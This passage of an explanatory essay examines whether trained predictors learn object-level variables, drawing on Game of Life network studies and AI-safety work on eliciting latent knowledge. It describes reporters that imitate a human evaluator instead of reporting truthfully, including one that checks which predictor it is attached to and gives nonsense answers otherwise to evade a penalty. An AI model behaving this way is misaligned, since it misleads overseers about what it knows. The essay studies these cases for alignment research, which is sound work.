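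The limit on layers matters in practice. Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, studied automata whose cells form a single row. Given ten successive rows produced by an unfamiliar rule, a four-layer transformer predicted 96% of the cells in the next row correctly. A transformer trained to predict the row after that instead got only 80% right. Networks trained to predict four future rows at once needed at least 2 layers to predict the first row accurately, 4 for the second, 7 for the third and 10 for the fourth. This suggests that they applied the rule repeatedly instead of finding a shortcut. But the rules were random and changed from one example to the next, so the networks had little opportunity to learn about lasting objects.

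A glider variable would also have done little to help Springer and Kenyon's multi-step networks, because they predicted at most five steps ahead, and a glider moves only about one cell in that time.

### A network trained to form coarse variables

In *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a network called NIS+ on Life and found that it could predict gliders from a compressed version of the board. This is the closest published result to a learned glider variable, but the network was trained to do more than predict.

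NIS+ has three parts. An encoder φ compresses the board *x* into a smaller "macro-state", a function *f* predicts the next macro-state, and a decoder φ† turns this back into cells. Training looks for the parts that

maximise *J*(*f*), while keeping φ†(*f*(φ(*x*ₜ))) close to the true board *x*ₜ₊₁.

*J* is the effective information of *f*, which measures how much the present macro-state determines the next one when every macro-state is equally likely. It can be higher for a coarser description. Suppose a system has eight states. If it starts in one of the first seven, it jumps at random among those seven, and if it starts in the eighth, it stays there. Knowing the present state gives just over half a bit of information about the next. If the first seven are grouped into one state, the system has two states and never leaves the one it is in, so knowing the present state gives a full bit.

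The network's design also requires compression. The encoder reduces each three-by-three block of cells to one position in a smaller grid and combines two successive boards into one macro-state. The network then predicts the next two boards. Yang and colleagues first trained it on boards that had run for 100 steps from random starting states. It reproduced common still and flickering patterns but predicted gliders only vaguely, because they were rare in those boards. After training on boards with two gliders, it predicted gliders more clearly, even on a board with three.

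The experiment shows that a compressed description can keep enough detail to predict a glider for a short time, but not that a network would form such a description on its own. A version without the reward for effective information is closer to prediction alone, but it had the same built-in compression. It predicted less accurately on all eight types of pattern in one comparison. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether any single part of the macro-state stood for a glider, and two steps are too few for a glider to move a full cell diagonally.

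Searches of the literature found no study that looked for glider variables in a network trained only to predict Life many steps ahead. It would take little compute to train a network with 10 or 20 layers to predict boards 100 steps ahead, using boards with many gliders and some collisions, and then look for units that respond to a glider's position and heading. Finding them with a probe would not be enough to show that the network uses a glider variable, since a single weighted sum of the raw cells can recognise a glider shape. A better test would be to change the encoded heading and check whether the network then predicts the glider 25 cells away in the new direction.

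## Whether a learned predictor could be a pure low-level simulator

The networks that apply Conway's rule to each cell are pure low-level simulators, so training can produce such predictors in a toy world. Since 2021, AI safety researchers have debated whether a predictor of the real world could work the same way, and what it would mean if one did. Their arguments rest mostly on thought experiments, but the trained networks in earlier sections provide evidence about several of the assumptions.

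### Why a low-level predictor makes honest answers expensive

In the vault example, Christiano and colleagues call the honest reporter the "direct translator" and the one that imitates a human viewer the "human simulator". Both give the same answers in training, so the researchers looked for a penalty that would steer training toward the direct translator.

One idea is to penalise complexity. The human simulator must contain a model of how people reason about the world, while the translator only has to specify where the predictor represents each human concept.

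Their counterexample is a predictor that computes with low-level physics. The size of the human simulator depends only on the human model, but the translator gets longer as the predictor's variables get further from human ones. To count the people in a room, the translator might have to identify atoms from fields, molecules from atoms and solid bodies from molecules. At some point it becomes longer than the human simulator, and a penalty on length then favours the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. A penalty on computing time can fail similarly, because if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question.

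A cleverer penalty, on reporters that work with many different predictors, also fails when the predictor simulates low-level physics. The human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that outputs one, whereas a translator fits one particular predictor. But a human simulator can avoid the penalty by first checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. This check requires a stored description of the predictor, which is short if the predictor has many variables but few laws, as in the Game of Life network whose 23 parameters work for a board of any size.

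### The cost of storing a pattern

Christiano and colleagues make the argument about complexity more precise in their Game of Life appendix. Their predictor assigns a probability to every possible history of the board. It discards the histories that conflict with the observed cell counts and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The people in this world know five kinds of object and two catch-all categories, "active" and "stable", for anything confusing. They also know rules for how these behave, such as that an active region emits a glider on 2% of steps. Every question is about the probability that a given object is in a given place at a given time.

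The translator looks up the object's cell pattern and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears at the right place and time. The human simulator converts each history into cell counts and infers which objects a person would believe were there. The translator therefore has to store every object's pattern, while the human simulator has to store the rules for how objects behave. The storage needed for a pattern grows in proportion to its number of cells, and Christiano and colleagues assume that the storage needed for the rules grows more slowly.

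For example, suppose the rules take 10,000 bits. A single glider shape takes 9 bits at one bit per cell, so the translator is much shorter. An object that fills a 1,000-by-1,000 block takes 1 million bits, so the human simulator is shorter even if its rules have doubled in length.

The proportional resource requirement applies only to patterns without regularities. A diamond is one small arrangement of carbon atoms repeated many times, so a translator could store that arrangement once, with a rule for repeating it. People are harder to specify because their atoms are arranged differently from person to person and from moment to moment. A translator would need a general test for a person instead of a stored pattern. The appendix therefore shows that honest translation can require more resources than imitation, but it doesn't show that this would happen for the objects people ask about.

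Christiano and colleagues write that the physics example "isn't particularly realistic" and that nobody could extend it without limit, because the physical world has finite complexity. If such a predictor did arise, they think a suitable penalty could probably select the translator fairly easily. They worry much more about "messy" mismatches, in which the predictor's computations match nothing a person would recognise as an abstraction at any level. They also imagine a predictor that forecasts society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants or believes.

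Christiano and colleagues also concede that physical laws alone can't predict what happens in a room. The predictor must also know which arrangements of atoms are likely at the start, and some of those arrangements are people. This knowledge includes everything the predictor knows about human psychology, so the predictor can't be simple to describe. They doubt that this makes the penalty work, because both reporters contain an account of how people answer questions and so both benefit from the overlap, but they leave the matter unsettled.

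The concession bears more directly on whether a pure low-level simulator could predict the real world, because a predictor needs some component that captures what people are like to predict arrangements of atoms that form people. It would probably have variables for people in its starting conditions, even if it used only physical laws from then on.

### Finding a glider that has no variable

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) proposes a way to locate an object for which the predictor has no variable, using the correlations that the object explains. In its example, imaginary scientists can see only two cells of a Life board, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each is live 0.1% of the time. If the cells were independent, A would be live and B would be live 100 steps later 0.0001% of the time. The scientists observe this pattern 0.01% of the time,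 or 100 times as often. They suspect that an object travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing what it looks like.

They then train a predictor that reproduces the readings. Suppose the predictor fills a large grid at random with 10% of the cells live, applies the rule for 1,000 steps and outputs the states of A and B. It has no variable for a glider. They propose searching for an explanation of why the correlation appears in its output.

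Treating every cell as independent doesn't explain the correlation. A better argument includes the chance that the random starting board contains a glider. A glider with a given heading has four possible shapes, each with five live cells, so the chance is about 4 × 0.1⁵, or 0.004%, per cell. If nothing is in its way, the glider passes through A and reaches B 100 steps later. This rough estimate is 40 times the rate expected from coincidence.

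The explanation can then be used to detect gliders. When A and B show the pattern in a new case, a program checks whether a glider formed in the simulation and had a clear path, as the explanation describes. If not, something else produced the readings, such as a coincidence or a machine built to imitate a glider.

This method can also reject real gliders. A glider gun is a pattern that keeps emitting gliders. The explanation covers only gliders that were on the board at the start, so the detector would flag the gun's gliders as anomalies. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center think this problem could be serious. They suggest looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, which would be the glider rather than whatever produced it, but they are not sure this would work.

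The post is a thought experiment, and its explanation comes from people who already know what gliders are. It doesn't show that an automatic search could find such an explanation in a trained network. But it makes the lack of a glider variable less of an obstacle in principle, because the simulation still contains the events that cause the readings.

### Natural abstractions and the quantum simulator

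John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agrees that good prediction doesn't require variables for objects. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains the trees, but someone would still have to specify which molecules make up a tree. Wentworth nevertheless expects trained networks to form a simple variable for trees, a view known as the natural abstraction hypothesis.

Only a small amount of information about a tree, such as its size and location, helps predict its effects on distant things. The exact positions of its molecules don't help, because noise from everything in between drowns out their effects. A simulator with unlimited capacity could track every detail, but a real network can't, so it benefits from keeping only a summary of what matters at a distance. By this argument, the world largely determines which summaries are useful, so networks and people should often arrive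 at similar ones.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, basically rejects this hypothesis. Wentworth quotes Yudkowsky's earlier statement that an AI's internal contents are probably "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking", and gives Yudkowsky's position a 10–20% chance of being right.

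Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than the earlier statement. He expected noticeable overlap with human concepts in the purely predictive parts of an AI's picture of nature, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons there. He expected less overlap for concepts tied to possible actions, and still less for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". He put human values in this last group. Separately, he worried that machine learning might fail to direct an AI toward an intended goal even if the AI had a suitable concept, and suggested that more of the disagreement was about this.

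When another commenter asked how an AI could predict people without understanding their concepts, Wentworth described an AI that simulates the whole world with quantum fields, the basic quantities of particle physics. The simulated people would have human concepts, but the AI would not use those concepts in its own reasoning. To answer an exam question, it could simulate the result of each possible answer and choose the one the simulated grader marks correct. Wentworth was playing devil's advocate and said that presumably nobody expects a strong AI to work this way.

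A commenter on this example asked what such a system would do after training on a philosopher's judgments. It might have learned to predict the philosopher, the sound waves in one part of a room, or the contents of one computer's memory. All three could fit the training data but differ once the philosopher had left. A critic replied that training on large amounts of English should teach the system to translate well between its own variables and ordinary language, and thought there was little incentive to learn a document's physical location.

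Neither Wentworth nor Yudkowsky predicts a pure simulator, so they disagree less than the quantum example suggests. There are still reasons to take the idea seriously. Training rewards accurate predictions, whatever variables produce them. Summaries discard details that can matter, such as a stray cell that destroys a glider. Networks that reuse the same weights are also well suited to simple laws that apply everywhere, and a network with more computing power has less need for shortcuts.

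The argument against a learned predictor being a pure low-level simulator is mainly about the computation required. A physical simulation has to track an enormous number of parts, most of which the predictor can't observe and which hardly affect what it has to predict. A network that uses its limited capacity for useful summaries should predict better than one that attempts the full simulation and runs out of capacity. Whether this argument or the opposing one applies depends on the data and the task.

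### Conditions that favour a pure simulator

Whether a learned predictor could be a pure low-level simulator depends first on what it can observe. The Game of Life networks receive every cell, so they can apply the rule directly. A predictor in the vault receives camera images and would have to infer the atoms. Even in the simplest example of such inference in the 2021 appendix, where a block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells contains five live cells, the predictor must assign a probability to each of about 8 × 10²⁷ possible arrangements.

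Variables for objects make this much easier. Suppose the rest of the board is empty and the count stays at five. Almost all the arrangements soon become impossible, because scattered cells die. The only patterns left are the glider and the boat, a five-cell pattern that stays still. Together they have about 20 million possible positions and shapes, and a predictor could store these possibilities compactly as "a glider or a boat, somewhere in this block".

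Predictors of the real world normally observe only part of it, so this argument extends well to larger systems. It doesn't guarantee that their variables will be the ones humans use. In Rayworld, networks also saw only part of the scene, but they seem to have extended the recent images without computing the discs' positions.

The time between predictions also matters, because a glider variable saves work only when a network predicts many steps ahead. GraphCast, which has cyclone features, predicts the weather in six-hour steps. But the evidence on long steps is limited, because nobody has yet tested this with gliders.

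Every realistic predictor takes long steps compared with a simulation of individual atoms, even a large video predictor that produces only one frame at a time. Atomic simulations typically advance by about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so they would need about 40 trillion steps to cover one frame at 25 frames per second.

Computing power is the condition most likely to change as networks grow. The small Life networks have enough capacity to process every cell. GraphCast has far fewer activations than weather values, which favors combining them, but compression alone doesn't explain why one of the combinations should match a cyclone. Scaling up won't give a network enough activations to represent every atom separately. One gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a network with a trillion activations would have one for every 50 billion atoms.

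More capacity could still change which summaries a network uses. A larger weather network might represent a storm through many small air currents and rely less on a single cyclone variable. It could therefore move away from human concepts and still be far from a pure low-level simulator. Existing studies don't show whether larger networks move toward or away from human concepts, since few compare the same variable across networks of very different sizes.

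When a program fills a Game of Life board at random, a predictor can model the starting state without representing objects. Real scenes have histories, which make some features occur together. The Alignment Research Center argues, using the example of strawberries, that even a predictor that runs on detailed physics must account for supermarkets containing objects that are red, seeded and sweet all at once. Its expectations about the starting state therefore already include something like "strawberry".

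The closest experimental support comes from chess. Networks trained on human games internally represent an estimate of the players' skill, which would not help them predict random games. This suggests that networks learn variables describing the processes that generate their data, and the same should be true of larger predictors, whose data come from more varied sources. It applies less to a predictor that receives the complete current state, because it doesn't have to infer the scene's starting state.

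A pure simulation of atoms would require all of these conditions to hold, and none of them holds in the real world. A predictor trained on cameras or other ordinary sensors is therefore very unlikely to learn one. A network that works only with pixels is much easier to imagine. It would also be low-level relative to its data, but it wouldn't contain a simulation of the room, so there might be no information about a stolen diamond for a reporter to find.

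### Summaries that people would not recognise

Ruling out a pure simulator doesn't establish that a network uses human concepts. There are at least three possible outcomes, and they create different work for an honest reporter:

| Outcome | What the reporter must do | Closest trained example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Assemble each object from its smallest parts | Networks that apply the Life rule to each cell |
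| Human-like summaries | Find the variable and read it | Cyclone features in GraphCast |
| Summaries unlike human ones | Work out how unfamiliar variables relate to human concepts | Partly finished images in Rayworld, features tied to GraphCast's mesh |

GraphCast, a single network, has some features that follow cyclones and others that stay on fixed nodes of its mesh, and its forecasts depend on both kinds. A network can also represent a familiar concept in an unfamiliar format. Video networks spread the direction of motion over dozens of dimensions, but a linear probe can still read it, so the reporter's task remains fairly easy. The task is harder when a variable groups things in a way people have no word for.

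Another comment on Wentworth's post describes how a system could understand human concepts without relying on them. An adult can understand a four-year-old's theory that governments do bad things because evil people run them, and use it to predict what the child will say, while using a different theory to predict what governments will do. A powerful predictor might similarly have a variable for what people believe about the diamond and something less familiar for where the diamond is. A reporter trained on human answers could easily learn to read the variable for beliefs.

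### Why a variable does not guarantee an honest report

The same problem can arise when the predictor has exactly the variable that people ask about. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study this case mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a network of variables that cause one another, and assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so there is no mismatch of concepts.

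An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it reports what the AI's own model makes most probable. If the AI has observed *o*, the answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest when

P(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every other possible value *ŷ*,

where P is the probability in the AI's model. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations settle the answer. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train honesty.

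The difficulty is that an evaluator can reward only what it judges to be true. In one of their examples, a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and the AI learns to predict the labels. If every training label is right, the AI can get a perfect score by reporting either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. The two reports differ when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

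Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this situation. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every AI that earns the best possible reward under all changes to its environment imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator. The second result, their impossibility theorem, assumes that the training method does not favor any AI over others that do equally well in the training situations.

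The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. If a method treats all AIs with a perfect training score equally, and one of them is an imitator, the method might produce the imitator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. Real training favours some solutions over others, and the penalties that Christiano and colleagues considered are attempts to make it favour honest ones. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use the network's activations to choose between AIs that give identical answers, so the paper's title is broader than its result.

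The other, narrower assumptions are that each question has a single value as its answer and that the AI is not mistaken about what it observes. The result about learnable mistakes also requires that the AI's answers affect its reward only directly, not by changing the world. This requirement would fail if people used the answers to choose a plan for the vault and then scored the outcome.

Friedl and colleagues nevertheless identify a problem that remains after researchers find a high-level variable. Suppose a predictor has one variable for whether the diamond is in the vault and another for whether the video shows it there. The two agree in every training case that people can check. Reading either one takes a reporter of about the same complexity, so a complexity penalty wouldn't favor one over the other. A researcher who fits a probe to the same cases couldn't tell from them which variable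 it reads.

A researcher could tell the variables apart by changing one of them, leaving the current image unchanged, and having the predictor show someone picking up the stone and testing it. The test result should change if the researcher changed the variable for the diamond, but not if they changed the one for the image. This works only if the predictor uses the variables in that way and people can think of a test whose result they would understand.
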